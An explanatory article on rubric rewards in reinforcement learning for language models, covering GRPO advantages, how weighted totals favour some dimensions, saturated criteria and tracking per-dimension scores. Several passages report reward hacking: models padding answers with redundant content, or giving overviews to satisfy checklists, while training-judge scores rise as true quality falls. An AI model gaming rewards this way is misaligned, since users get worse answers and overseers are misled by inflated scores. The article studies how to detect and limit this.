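# Balanced and one-sided improvement in reinforcement learning with rubric rewards

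## What is a rubric reward, and what would balanced improvement mean?

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own attempts. The model writes a response, and a program or another model gives it a score, called the reward. Training then updates the model's parameters to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. In mathematics and programming, rewards are easy to compute because a program can compare the final answer with the known one or run the code against tests. No such check exists for a medical question or an essay, where a response can be accurate but incomplete, or can cover everything at such length that the reader misses the point.

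Rubric rewards are one way around this. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria, usually specific to one prompt. A second language model, the judge, marks each criterion as met or not met by the response, and the reward is the weighted share marked as met. The training algorithm receives only this number for each response, even when two responses differ in many ways.

When the average of those numbers climbs from 0.5 to 0.6 over a training run, the model may have improved on everything the rubric covers, or only on a few easy or heavily weighted qualities while the rest stayed flat or got worse. Improvement is balanced when the gains are spread across the qualities in the rubric, and one-sided when a few qualities account for the rise.

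### One training step, worked through

Suppose a user who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks whether ibuprofen is all right for a sore knee. An invented rubric for this prompt could have four criteria:

1. The response states that ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding for people on warfarin (weight 4).
2. It suggests asking a doctor or pharmacist about paracetamol instead (weight 2).
3. It suggests a remedy that is not a drug, such as ice or rest (weight 2).
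4. It pads the answer with material the user did not ask for (weight −2).

The last weight is negative because the criterion describes a fault.

The model in training first writes several responses to the same prompt, which differ because the sampling is random. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, sampled 16 per prompt, but the example here uses four. The judge then gives each response a yes or a no on each criterion. In their runs, the judge was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model.

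Next the verdicts have to become a reward. Write $w_k$ for the weight of criterion $k$, and let $g_k$ be 1 if the judge finds that the criterion holds and 0 if not. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula that has room for negative criteria:

$$R=\frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\,g_k+\sum_{w_k<0}|w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

The top line adds the weights of the good things present to the weights of the bad things absent. The bottom line is the most a response could collect, so the reward always lies between 0 and 1, and prompts with long and short rubrics stay comparable. A response that meets the first three criteria but rambles earns (4 + 2 + 2 + 0) / 10 = 0.8. Here are all four responses:

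| Response | Bleeding risk (4) | Paracetamol (2) | Ice or rest (2) | Padding (−2) | Reward | Group advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes | yes | 0.8 | +1.41 |
| B | yes | no | no | no | 0.6 | 0 |
| C | no | yes | yes | no | 0.6 | 0 |
| D | no | no | yes | no | 0.4 | −1.41 |

The last column comes from Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the training algorithm behind most of the rubric runs in the literature. It first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training models for mathematics. The usual algorithm before it, PPO, trains a second network, often about as large as the model itself, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and compares each response with its siblings:

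$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\bar R}{\sigma_R}$$

Here $\bar R$ is the mean of the group's rewards and $\sigma_R$ is their standard deviation. In the example the mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.14, which puts response A 1.41 standard deviations above the group. (That divides by the number of responses. Some implementations divide by one fewer, which gives 1.22; *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention among the things that affect the estimate.)

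GRPO then assigns each response's advantage to every token (a word or piece of a word) in that response. It updates the model's parameters to make the tokens of A more probable and the tokens of D less probable. A clipping rule limits how much the algorithm can gain from changing any token's probability in one update, and GRPO also penalizes large departures from a reference copy of the model. The cycle then repeats with new prompts.

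Response A's padding gets the same +1.41 as its warning about bleeding, because the algorithm doesn't track which passage earned the reward. Responses B and C get the same reward, although B contains the most important fact and C omits it. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) criticizes adding up points more generally because different patterns of verdicts can produce the same total. The advantage also depends only on how a response's reward compares with the others in its group. If all four responses had earned 0.8, every advantage would be zero and the reward would not change the model. When a group's rewards barely differ, dividing by their small standard deviation turns a small difference into a large advantage. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this amplification as one of the biases built into GRPO.

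Gunjal and colleagues phrase criteria about faults positively, as in "The response avoids misinformation", and give them ordinary positive weights. The arithmetic is the same, so "does not pad the answer", at weight +2, would give the four responses above the rewards they already have. Mahmoud and colleagues allow negative weights in their formula, but every weight in their own datasets is positive.

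### Where the method came from

Grading free text against explicit criteria was first used to evaluate models, and three papers in the summer of 2025 used it to train them. Gunjal and colleagues had OpenAI models write rubrics of 7 to 20 items from reference answers, for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts. Each item had a label that set its weight: 1.0 for "Essential", 0.7 for "Important", 0.3 for "Optional" and 0.9 for "Pitfall". They then trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, their best variant achieved a relative improvement of up to 31% over training on a judge's plain 1-to-10 rating.

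In that best variant, the judge received the whole rubric and gave a single rating, weighing the criteria itself instead of using a fixed weighted sum. Gunjal and colleagues found the fixed sum easier to control and interpret, but potentially brittle. Later work on reward hacking has mostly used the sum anyway. It has the advantage of producing a verdict on every criterion, so researchers can see where the gains went.

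*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) uses nearly the same idea. A model extracts a checklist of yes/no requirements from each instruction and rates the importance of each from 0 to 100. A judge scores the response on every item, with help from a small program when code can check the item. The response's overall score is the average of its item scores, weighted by importance. Unlike the method above, training samples two responses per prompt, labels the better one "chosen" and the worse one "rejected", and applies direct preference optimization to these pairs, so there is no group advantage.

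In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) built a bank of more than 10,000 rubrics, written by people, language models, or both together. They treated the weighted sum as a baseline and added further rules, including a veto that cancels the reward from all other items when a response fails a critical one. So the concern that a plain sum would produce lopsided models dates from about the time rubric rewards were introduced.

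It is harder to say how much the big laboratories rely on rubric rewards. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds rubric-like criteria in the technical reports for Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4. According to the survey, the DeepSeek-V4 report describes rubric-guided reinforcement learning data for hard-to-verify tasks, and the GLM-5 report defines criteria such as creativity, coherence and consistency over long dialogues for chat and role-playing data. The survey adds that laboratories often document these practices only in part. Most of the evidence outsiders can check therefore comes from research runs on small open models.

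### Criteria and dimensions

A criterion is one checkable requirement, such as "suggests asking about paracetamol". A dimension is a group of criteria that assess the same quality. In the warfarin rubric, the criterion on bleeding risk belongs to factual accuracy, the two on alternative remedies to completeness, and the one on padding to conciseness.

Grouping criteria by quality lets researchers follow a quality through a training run. A criterion about paracetamol has no counterpart in a prompt about tax law, so nobody can plot it across a dataset, but most datasets have plenty of criteria about completeness. In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) had GPT-5.4 assign each criterion for chat prompts to exactly one of five dimensions: instruction following, factual reliability, reasoning helpfulness, communication style and safety boundary. The criteria for a single prompt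 covered two to five of these dimensions.

A dimension's score is the same weighted share as before, calculated over only that dimension's criteria. The total reward is the mean of the dimension scores, each weighted by the combined weight of its criteria. Response A scores 1 on accuracy, 1 on completeness and 0 on conciseness. These dimensions carry 40%, 40% and 20% of the weight, so the total is again 0.8. Splitting the reward this way doesn't change the total, as long as each criterion belongs to exactly one dimension.

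The meaning of "dimension" varies between papers. Huang and colleagues call each item of a rubric a dimension, so the paracetamol criterion would be a dimension of its own.

### Four ways for the same total to rise

Take those three dimensions with the same shares, and a training run that starts at 0.50 on each. The total then rises to 0.60. Any of the following could have happened:

| | Accuracy (40%) | Completeness (40%) | Conciseness (20%) | Total |
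|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Broad gain | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Partial gain | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Trade | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Empty gain | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

In a broad gain, all dimensions improve. In a partial gain, some improve and the rest stay the same. In a trade, some improve while others fall, and the total rises because the dimensions that improved carry more weight or changed more. Xia and colleagues saw something close to both a partial gain and a trade in one chat run. The total kept rising while communication style stagnated, and when they looked at the conciseness criteria separately, the score on those declined steadily.

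An empty gain is a rise in scores without any improvement in the responses. Its row in the table is deliberately identical to the row for a broad gain, because no breakdown of the training judge's verdicts can distinguish the two. Telling them apart requires some judgement from outside the training loop. An empty gain can happen when the judge credits criteria that the responses do not meet, or when the rubric leaves out a quality that has got worse.

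In the checklist paper's early experiments, models trained for checklist completion sometimes produced a high-level overview of the response instead of the response itself. The remedy was to add a requirement to every checklist, at the maximum weight, that the response address the request directly and contain no off-topic material.

*Autorubric* (2026) presents a framework for grading with rubrics and reports a small training run. The mean score on 81 validation prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795, and the number of responses that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30. Responses also became a third shorter, so padding is unlikely to explain the gain. But the mean alone doesn't show whether all the criteria improved, only some did, or some improved while others got worse. It is also slightly inflated, because the best checkpoint was chosen using the same prompts.

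A run can move from one outcome to another during training. Over-optimisation means training on an imperfect measure past the point where the intended quality stops rising or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it for learned reward models, which are networks that predict which response a person would prefer. As training raised the score from such a model, the score from a larger "gold" model that stood in for human judgement first rose and then declined. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines the term more narrowly, as only the stretch where true reward falls, so a plateau would not count.

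The same curve appears with rubrics. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on medical rubrics for 600 steps. During training, the judge that supplied the reward and a stronger judge both graded the model on a separate set of medical prompts. The stronger judge's score peaked around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising. The stronger judge can also be wrong, but if it were only stricter by a constant amount, its scores would have been lower but kept rising too.

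Uneven gains are not in themselves a sign of gaming, because the model may have had more to learn on one dimension than on another. Suppose its score rises from 0.95 to 0.97 on accuracy and from 0.40 to 0.70 on completeness. The gain on completeness is fifteen times as large, but accuracy had much less headroom, which is the distance between the starting score and the maximum. The model gained 40% of the headroom on accuracy and 50% on completeness, so the two gains are close to even by that measure.

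Uneven improvement can also be what the rubric's author wanted. Gunjal and colleagues hold that factual correctness must outweigh secondary matters such as stylistic clarity, so a run that improves accuracy a lot and style a little fits that priority.

Improvement on some goals can be real even when performance on others falls, because goals sometimes conflict. Huang and colleagues found that training on strict constraint-following and open-ended creative work together often lowered overall performance. They called this a "seesaw effect", tentatively attributed it to conflicting objectives, and trained the two in separate stages instead. The resulting model gained 5.2 points on average over seven benchmarks but lost 1.85 on IFEval, a test of instruction following. That loss matters to users who care about exact instructions, but it isn't evidence that the model's results on the other six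 benchmarks came from cheating.

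## Why can a single total favour some dimensions over others?

Write $r_d$ for a response's score on dimension $d$, and $p_d$ for that dimension's share of the rubric's weight. The rubric reward is then a weighted mean:

$$R=\sum_d p_d\,r_d$$

GRPO uses only the differences between responses to the same prompt. A dimension's influence on the model therefore depends on its weight, on how much its score varies between those responses, and on whether the responses that do well on it also do well on the other dimensions. As a result, a dimension with 20% of the weight can have more or less than 20% of the influence.

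### Each dimension's share of the signal

The variance of the total within a group measures how far apart the rewards are. Because the total is a sum, its variance splits into one term per dimension:

$$\mathrm{Var}(R)=\sum_d p_d\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_d,R)$$

The covariance is positive when responses with above-average scores on dimension $d$ tend to have above-average totals, and negative when they tend to have below-average totals. Dividing by the variance gives each dimension's share:

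$$s_d=\frac{p_d\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_d,R)}{\mathrm{Var}(R)}$$

The shares sum to 1, but any one of them can be negative.

To see why $s_d$ is a share of the training signal, suppose an update makes each sampled response slightly more or less likely, in proportion to its group advantage. The expected total rises, and $s_d$ is the fraction of that rise that comes from dimension $d$. If $s_d$ is negative, the expected score on that dimension falls. Real updates change parameters that all responses and prompts depend on, so the share indicates whether one group pushes a dimension's score up or down, but it can't forecast a whole run.

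Here are four responses to one prompt, graded on completeness and conciseness:

| Response | Completeness (80%) | Conciseness (20%) | Total | Group advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.32 | −1.53 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.50 | −0.22 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.62 | +0.65 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.68 | +1.09 |

The variance of the totals is 0.0189. Completeness has a covariance of 0.03 with the total, so its share of that variance is 0.8 × 0.03 / 0.0189, or about 1.27. Conciseness has a covariance of −0.0255, so its share is about −0.27. Training reinforces response 4 most, even though it is by far the least concise of the four.

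If a response with an advantage of 1 becomes 10% more likely, and the others change in proportion, expected completeness rises from 0.500 to 0.522 and expected conciseness falls from 0.650 to 0.631. The loss is nearly as large as the gain, but the total still rises from 0.530 to 0.544 because completeness has four times the weight of conciseness.

### Weight and number of criteria

A dimension's weight affects its share of the signal twice, once directly and once through the total. If the dimensions vary equally and are uncorrelated, their shares are proportional to the squares of their weights, so weights of 80% and 20% produce shares of 94% and 6%.

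A dimension can get its weight from a few heavy criteria or from many light ones, and these affect the variance of the total differently. Doubling the weight of every criterion in a dimension quadruples the dimension's contribution to that variance. If the verdicts are independent, doubling the number of criteria only doubles the contribution, because an average over more verdicts varies less. But the verdicts on near-duplicate criteria agree, so adding a copy of a criterion has the same effect as doubling its weight.

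Rubrics can be very uneven across dimensions. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (Lan, 2026) reproduces a HealthBench rubric for a physician's question about cardiac arrest guidelines. Nine of its ten criteria concern accuracy and one concerns completeness. Xia, Xu and Shi found that, in their chat run, the dimensions whose scores rose carried much more weight than those whose scores stayed flat or fell. This fits the formula, but five dimensions in one run are little evidence, and the more heavily weighted ones may also have been easier to improve.

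### Differences in spread

Two dimensions with equal weight can still contribute very unequally to the total. If one has a standard deviation of 0.3 across the group and the other 0.1, and they are uncorrelated, the first accounts for 90% of the variance in the total. A dimension on which all responses score about the same, whether high or low, hardly affects which response comes out ahead.

Lan measured the spread for five dimensions on HealthBench. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, wrote 16 responses to each prompt before any training, and the larger Qwen3-32B judged them. The average variance within a group ranged from 0.16 for communication quality to 0.20 for instruction following and context awareness. Differences that small would matter much less than the difference between weights of 80% and 20%. But these figures are averages over thousands of prompts, so the gaps on single prompts can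 be larger. They also describe a model at the start of training, before it has mastered some dimensions and not others.

### Criteria on which every response gets the same verdict

The variance of a yes/no criterion is $q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the fraction of responses that meet it. This is largest when half of the responses meet the criterion and zero when all or none do. A criterion that all or none of the responses meet adds the same amount to every reward, and subtracting the group mean removes it.

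No weight can prevent this. In the warfarin example, suppose all four responses had warned about bleeding, the criterion with weight 4. Their rewards would have been 0.8, 0.6, 1.0 and 0.8, with advantages of 0, −1.41, +1.41 and 0. Raising the weight from 4 to 40 would move the rewards closer together, to between 0.91 and 1, without changing the advantages. The weight is still in the denominator of the reward, but it scales the differences and their standard deviation equally, so it cancels when one is divided by the other. *RuACT* (2026) makes this argument in general form, except that the cancellation is not quite exact in the many implementations that add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.

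Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally* that a criterion's weight has to express both how much the criterion matters in the final answer and how much the model can learn from it now. In their data, many important criteria were already saturated or out of the model's reach, and the criteria that did separate responses were not always the most heavily weighted. Their method, POW3R, adapts the weights during training.

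*RuACT* analyses 122,768 prompt-criterion pairs from a GRPO run with Qwen3-4B on the medical prompts that Gunjal and colleagues built. Every response in the group met the criterion in 35.69% of pairs and none did in 25.19%, so 60.88% of the pairs gave no signal. This share stayed near 60% at the checkpoints shown, and three quarters of the groups contained criteria of both kinds.

These percentages depend partly on group size. If responses meet a criterion 90% of the time, all of them will meet it in 43% of groups of eight but only 19% of groups of 16. A larger group would therefore restore the training signal from some of the saturated criteria, but would require more sampling and judging.

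When every response in a group meets every criterion, their rewards are identical and the group contributes nothing to training. In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026), groups with identical rewards almost always arose this way, rather than from every response failing every criterion.

Saturation can help balance to some extent. When the model has mastered a dimension, that dimension stops contributing to the training signal, which then comes from the others. It contributes again once some responses start to fail. This protection is weak, though, because at a pass rate of 95%, about two thirds of groups of eight responses contain no failure, and those groups do nothing to discourage a slow decline.

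A saturated criterion can also leave room for improvement that a yes/no verdict doesn't register. In a test in *RuACT*, a separate judge gave finer scores to responses that had all received the same verdict. It found differences in quality for 71% of the saturated criteria, compared with 29% of the criteria that no response had met. This judge is also a language model, so its scores are weaker evidence than an expert's grading would be.

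### Behaviour the model rarely tries

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that appears in the samples. If the model often adds another warning unprompted but almost never asks the user a clarifying question, the samples' scores will differ on criteria about warnings from the first training step, but may not differ on criteria about questions for a long time.

A model may be able to do something even if it doesn't try it. *RuACT* describes an experiment on 100 criteria that no response in an initial group of eight had met. When sampled again with the ordinary prompt, Qwen3-4B met them 1.13% of the time, compared with 91.25% when the criterion was written into the prompt. Generic instructions achieved only 3.38%, although they were not matched in length to the specific ones. So the model could already produce most of the missing behaviour but rarely did so without being asked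 for it.

Sampling more is a slow way to find behaviour missing from the first responses. Among the criteria that no response met at first, 32 further samples produced a success for 17%, and 64 for 21%. After 200 steps of ordinary GRPO training, at least one of eight new responses met the criterion in 35.02% of these cases. Since 32 samples from the untrained model found successes for only 17%, most of that recovery probably came from training rather than luck. The model seems to learn some behaviour as a by-product of learning other things, but nearly two thirds of these criteria still had no success to reinforce.

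Dimensions whose rewarded behaviour is easy to find at the start therefore improve first, whatever the weights are. This lead is temporary if those dimensions saturate and the model then discovers the behaviour that the others reward, but it lasts if the habits learned early make that behaviour even less likely. Which of these happens depends largely on how the dimensions are correlated.

### Dimensions that move together or apart

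The covariance of a dimension with the total has a part of its own and a part that comes from the other dimensions:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(r_d,R)=p_d\,\mathrm{Var}(r_d)+\sum_{e\neq d}p_e\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_d,r_e)$$

The term before the sum can't be negative. A dimension with little weight can still rise if responses that are good on a heavily weighted dimension tend to be good on it too, and it can fall if the correlation is negative. In the four-response example, conciseness contributes +0.0145 through its own variance and −0.04 through its negative correlation with completeness. It would need about 41% of the weight in that group for its share to stop being negative.

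Xia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CriPO*, give an example at the level of single criteria. The rubric has four of them, worth 3, 3, 1 and 1 points, and the model writes four responses:

| Response | C1 (3) | C2 (3) | C3 (1) | C4 (1) | Points | Group advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | no | 6 | +1.61 |
| 2 | yes | no | yes | no | 4 | −0.23 |
| 3 | no | yes | yes | no | 4 | −0.23 |
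| 4 | yes | no | no | no | 3 | −1.15 |

Two responses meet C3, and both have negative advantages because each misses a criterion worth 3 points. Training therefore makes both responses less likely, along with the behaviour that C3 rewards. In the paper's terms, C3 is a suppressed criterion. This usually means that the advantages of the responses that meet the criterion add up to less than zero, which is the same condition as a negative share.

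Applying the share formula to the table gives 0.16 for C1, 0.95 for C2, −0.11 for C3 and 0 for C4. C1 and C2 are worth the same number of points, but C2 supplies about six times as much of the signal because the worst response happens to meet C1.

When Xia, Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on medical prompts, more than 25% of the prompts had at least one suppressed criterion throughout the run. Their count also includes criteria whose advantages add up to exactly zero, if no more than half the group meets them. Part of the 25% must be due to chance. A low-weight criterion unrelated to the others has a small positive share on average, but sampling noise in a small group will often make it negative. This noise tends to cancel out over many groups, so it slows learning on the criterion but doesn't reverse it. A dimension declines steadily only if its share is negative on average across prompts.

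### When two qualities really conflict

Two qualities can be compatible even if they are negatively correlated among the sampled responses. Suppose the earlier example had a fifth response, with 0.8 on completeness and 0.7 on conciseness. Its total would be 0.78, the highest in the group, so training would reinforce this concise response the most. The share of conciseness would rise from −0.27 to −0.15, which is still negative. Much of the original pressure against conciseness arose because no sample was both short and complete.

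Some conflicts are built into the task. Past some point, a response can't include more facts without becoming longer and harder to read. A total with fixed weights then sets an exchange rate between completeness and conciseness. With weights of 80% and 20%, the reward rises whenever the response gains more than a quarter of a point of completeness for each point of conciseness it loses. Moving from response 3 to response 4 gains 0.2 points of completeness and loses 0.5 points of conciseness, so the reward rises. This is the intended result if the rubric's writer meant the weights as exchange rates. But weights that came from labels such as "Important" or "Optional" were probably never meant to settle how much conciseness to give up for one more fact.

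Xia, Xu and Shi examined individual training samples to find out why conciseness fell in their chat run. The model had been listing irrelevant or redundant content, which helped it meet more criteria. A response doesn't need redundant content to be complete, so at least part of the decline was avoidable.

Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Focal Reward*, report response lengths that support the same conclusion. They trained three models on general and on scientific prompts with fixed weights, and the average response became roughly three to six times as long. In one of the six runs, the average rose from 681 to 3,473. A reward with adaptive weights reached practically the same average score (8.70 against 8.69 out of 10) with responses a third shorter, so the extra length was evidently not needed for that score.

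### Do fixed weights fall behind as training proceeds?

*Focal Reward* also contains a theorem about the disadvantage of fixed weights. In that paper, a judge compares responses in pairs and scores each one on every criterion from 0 to 10. The response with the higher weighted total wins. The theorem assumes that one of the two is the right one to reinforce at this stage of training, and concerns which weights make it least likely that the other wins.

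It assumes that, on average, the right response scores at least as high as the wrong one on each criterion. This average advantage, called the edge, must equal a constant times the criterion's original weight times its headroom raised to some positive power $\gamma_0$. Large random deviations must be rare, and the random part of the score difference must behave the same whichever response is right, have the same size on every criterion, and be uncorrelated between criteria.

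Under the assumptions about the average edge and the rarity of large deviations, the probability of picking the wrong response is at most $\exp(-\Xi/2)$. Here $\Xi$ (xi) is a signal-to-noise ratio: the square of the weighted edge, divided by the variance bound for the weighted noise. With the remaining assumptions, the weights that maximize $\Xi$ are the original weights multiplied by headroom to the power $\gamma_0$. The shortfall of the fixed weights is

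$$\Xi(\text{best})-\Xi(\text{fixed})=\frac{c^2\lVert w\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\,\mathrm{Var}_\mu\!\left(H^{\gamma_0}\right)$$

where $c$ is the constant in the edge, $\lVert w\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared original weights, $\sigma^2$ is the size of the noise and $H$ is headroom. The variance runs over the criteria and counts heavy ones more, in proportion to their squared weights.

Fixed weights achieve the highest possible $\Xi$ when all criteria have equal headroom, and they fall further below it as headroom becomes more uneven. For example, if two criteria of equal weight have headroom 0.9 and 0.1, and $\gamma_0 = 1$, the best weights are in the ratio 9 to 1, and equal weights achieve only 61% of the highest possible $\Xi$.

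The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that the edge grows with headroom, which is close to assuming the conclusion itself. The assumption fails for a yes/no criterion that no response meets. Headroom is at its maximum there, but the responses don't differ, so the edge is zero and a larger weight has no effect. Scores from 0 to 10 reduce this problem because they can register partial success. The conclusion also assumes uncorrelated noise, which leaves out the correlations that can give a dimension a negative share. The gap concerns a bound on mistakes in single comparisons at one moment in training. Huang, Zhao and colleagues say that the theory describes local credit and doesn't analyse convergence over a full run.

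In their own measurements, the effect of fixed weights looks milder than the theorem might suggest. They sorted criteria by the untrained model's score, counting those below 5 as hard and those above 8.5 as easy. In all six runs with fixed weights, the average on hard criteria rose by between 1.5 and 2.5 points, compared with 0.14 on easy ones. Hard criteria had far more room to improve, but in the run with Qwen2.5-7B on general prompts they also gained a larger share of the points available to them, 30% compared with 22% for easy criteria and 11% for those in between. Some of the gain on hard criteria is likely to be regression to the mean, since a criterion can be counted as hard because of an unluckily low first score. Even so, training with fixed weights improved weak criteria as well as strong ones, though the hard criteria still averaged only 4.3 to 6.2 afterwards, compared with about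 9.4 for easy ones.

### Does adding up the scores weaken the signal?

Lan offers a different explanation for the trouble with totals: adding up dimensions makes the rewards in a group more alike, and this weakens the learning signal. The proof assumes that every dimension has the same variance $\sigma^2$ and that the correlation between any two is below some $\rho$, which is itself less than 1. Then

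$$\mathrm{Var}(R)<\sigma^2\Big(\rho+(1-\rho)\sum_d p_d^2\Big)<\sigma^2$$

Averaging the dimensions into one total usually reduces variance. With five equally weighted dimensions and correlations of at most 0.5, the total has at most 60% of the variance of a single dimension. The reduction is largest when the dimensions are least correlated, and there would be none if they were perfectly correlated.

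If the dimensions have unequal variances, the total can vary more than one of them. For example, two uncorrelated dimensions with equal weights and variances of 0.09 and 0.01 give a total with a variance of 0.025. But in Lan's measurements on HealthBench, the total had a variance of 0.10, lower than that of any single dimension (0.16 to 0.20). If the five dimensions had equal weights and appeared in every rubric, which is only roughly true, their average correlation would be about 0.44. So responses from the untrained model that did well on one dimension tended to do well on the others, and strong negative correlations like the one in the four-response example were not typical.

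Smaller variance doesn't necessarily weaken the signal in GRPO, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. Halving every reward in the four-response example cuts the variance to a quarter but leaves the advantages at −1.53, −0.22, +0.65 and +1.09. Lan's paper uses the same formula for the advantage. Shrinking the reward differences would reduce the size of the updates in an algorithm that only subtracts the mean. In GRPO, it matters when the differences become so small that the constant added to the standard deviation affects the advantages, or that the judge's errors determine the order of the responses.

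Adding up scores can reduce the effect of judge errors. If the errors on five equally weighted dimensions are independent and of equal size, averaging cuts their variance to a fifth. The variance of Lan's totals was still about 55% of the average for a single dimension, so the total may then rank responses more reliably than any one dimension does.

Lan's alternative of training on one dimension at a time could still work better, for a reason unrelated to total variance. When the reward contains only one dimension, that dimension's share of the signal is 1, regardless of its weight in the full rubric or its correlation with the other dimensions. The other dimensions don't directly affect the reward during that stage, so their scores can fall until they are trained in turn.

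## How are scores on several dimensions tracked during training?

Training software usually plots the average reward of each batch of prompts. That curve combines all the dimensions, and because the prompts change from one step to the next, it also moves when a batch is unusually easy or hard. To track each dimension separately, researchers have to test the model periodically on the same prompts and record the result for every criterion.

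The field has no standard procedure for this. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics Beyond Evaluation*, come close to describing a complete one. They trained Qwen3-4B on science questions for 100 updates and followed six dimensions, which they call capabilities. A workable procedure, based largely on theirs, has six steps:

1. Fix an evaluation set of prompts that training does not use, along with their rubrics, the judge and the sampling settings.
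2. At each checkpoint (a saved copy of the model), sample responses to all of these prompts and store the judge's verdict on every criterion.
3. Map each criterion to one dimension before training starts, and leave the mapping alone afterwards.
4. Average the scores on each dimension within each prompt, then across prompts.
5. Put a confidence interval on each change.
6. Plot the average response length beside the scores.

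### Storing the verdicts

Huang, Zhang and colleagues tested the model on 128 questions before training, after updates 2 and 4, and then after every fourth update. With one response per question, those 27 checkpoints need 3,456 responses, about 14% of the 25,600 that the model wrote for its training updates.

The individual verdicts are worth keeping because nobody can recover them from an average. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *CoCA*, compared verdicts on the same test questions before and after training. Their correction rate is the fraction of initially unmet criteria that the model meets afterwards, and their regression rate is the fraction of initially met criteria that it then misses. Ordinary rubric training on medical prompts raised the score of Qwen3-8B from 54.2 to 65.0, with a correction rate of 36.7% and a regression rate of 10.8%. So criteria worth roughly 17 points went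 from unmet to met, and criteria worth roughly 6 points went the other way. (This treats all criteria as equally heavy, which is only an approximation. For science prompts, the same calculation gives a net gain of 2.2 points, when the actual gain was 4.8.)

Some of these changes are noise. If a model meets a criterion in half of its responses, two samples will differ on it half the time even without training. Sampling the starting model twice and computing both rates shows how much change to expect from chance alone.

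Judges sometimes fail to return a usable verdict. Huang, Zhang and colleagues counted such cases as zero on one benchmark and left them out on another. Counting them as zero can produce a false decline in the score if the model's responses get longer and the judge fails more often on long ones. It is safer to store "no verdict" as a separate value and check whether it becomes more common during training.

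### Grouping the criteria

The simplest way to group prompt-specific criteria is to write a short list of dimensions for the domain and have a language model classify each criterion, as Xia, Xu and Shi did with their five dimensions for chat. *Rubricon* (2026), a paper on generating rubrics automatically, uses seven categories: factual accuracy, safety, reasoning, instruction following, style, formatting and extraction. Safety takes up a larger share of the criteria in HealthBench, and reasoning is prominent in PRBench and Prof Bench, so a list that suits one domain could leave some dimensions with almost no criteria in another.

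Huang, Zhang and colleagues drew their list from the rubrics themselves. A language model read 64 questions with their criteria and proposed capabilities that recurred across them. After checks and merging, six remained:

- quantitative and formal derivation
- precise technical communication
- mechanistic and causal explanation
- design of experiments, computations and interventions
- comparison and synthesis of alternatives
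- assessment of evidence, assumptions and scope

They then mapped the criteria in two stages. First they sorted each question's criteria into two to five local groups of at least two criteria each. Then a model matched each local group to one of the six shared capabilities. The model did this twice, and the researchers accepted the match only if both answers agreed and both had a stated confidence of at least 0.8. A local group without an accepted match didn't count towards any shared capability.

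Agreement between the two answers is weak evidence that the match is right, because both came from the same model at temperature zero, which makes its output nearly repeatable. The paper also acknowledges that the stated confidences are not calibrated probabilities. A second model, or a person checking a sample, would be a better test.

Some groupings made for training are of limited use for tracking. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) groups the criteria in each medical rubric by the phases of a consultation. In triage, these are ruling out emergencies, working up the case and deciding where the patient should go. The method checks that every criterion belongs to exactly one group, and repairs or drops rubrics that fail. Researchers could track scores for these groups over time, but only across prompts that share the same phases.

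Some projects don't need to group their criteria. *DRACO* (2026) trains agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools. One version of the method applies the same 21 criteria to all 90 training tasks, so the score on each criterion can be plotted separately over training.

Xia, Xu and Shi set three requirements for a grouping. Each dimension should summarize a family of related criteria, the dimensions should be relatively independent, and every criterion should belong to exactly one of them. If the classifier can't place some criteria, an extra dimension called "other" can hold them, so the dimensions still add up to the total.

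A dimension should also be narrow enough that scores on its criteria tend to rise and fall together. In the chat data of Xia, Xu and Shi, conciseness criteria carried about a third of the weight of communication style. If the conciseness score falls by 0.12 while the score on the other criteria rises by 0.06, the score for communication style stays flat. But if a dimension is too narrow, few prompts cover it and its score is noisy.

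There is no single correct way to partition the criteria. Xia, Xu and Shi acknowledge that their partition is coarse and that other annotators might draw it differently. Regrouping the criteria to check whether a finding still holds takes little work, because the verdicts are stored and the model doesn't have to write new responses.

Criteria that nearly every response meets belong in the log, even though they are of little use as rewards. *DRACO* prunes criteria that rarely apply or rarely distinguish between responses. Among those it kept, the untrained model's failure rate ranged from 81.8% on protecting secret values to 2.8% on using only the allowed tools. The score for using only the allowed tools can hardly improve, but it could fall a long way, and the log would not show the drop if that criterion were left out.

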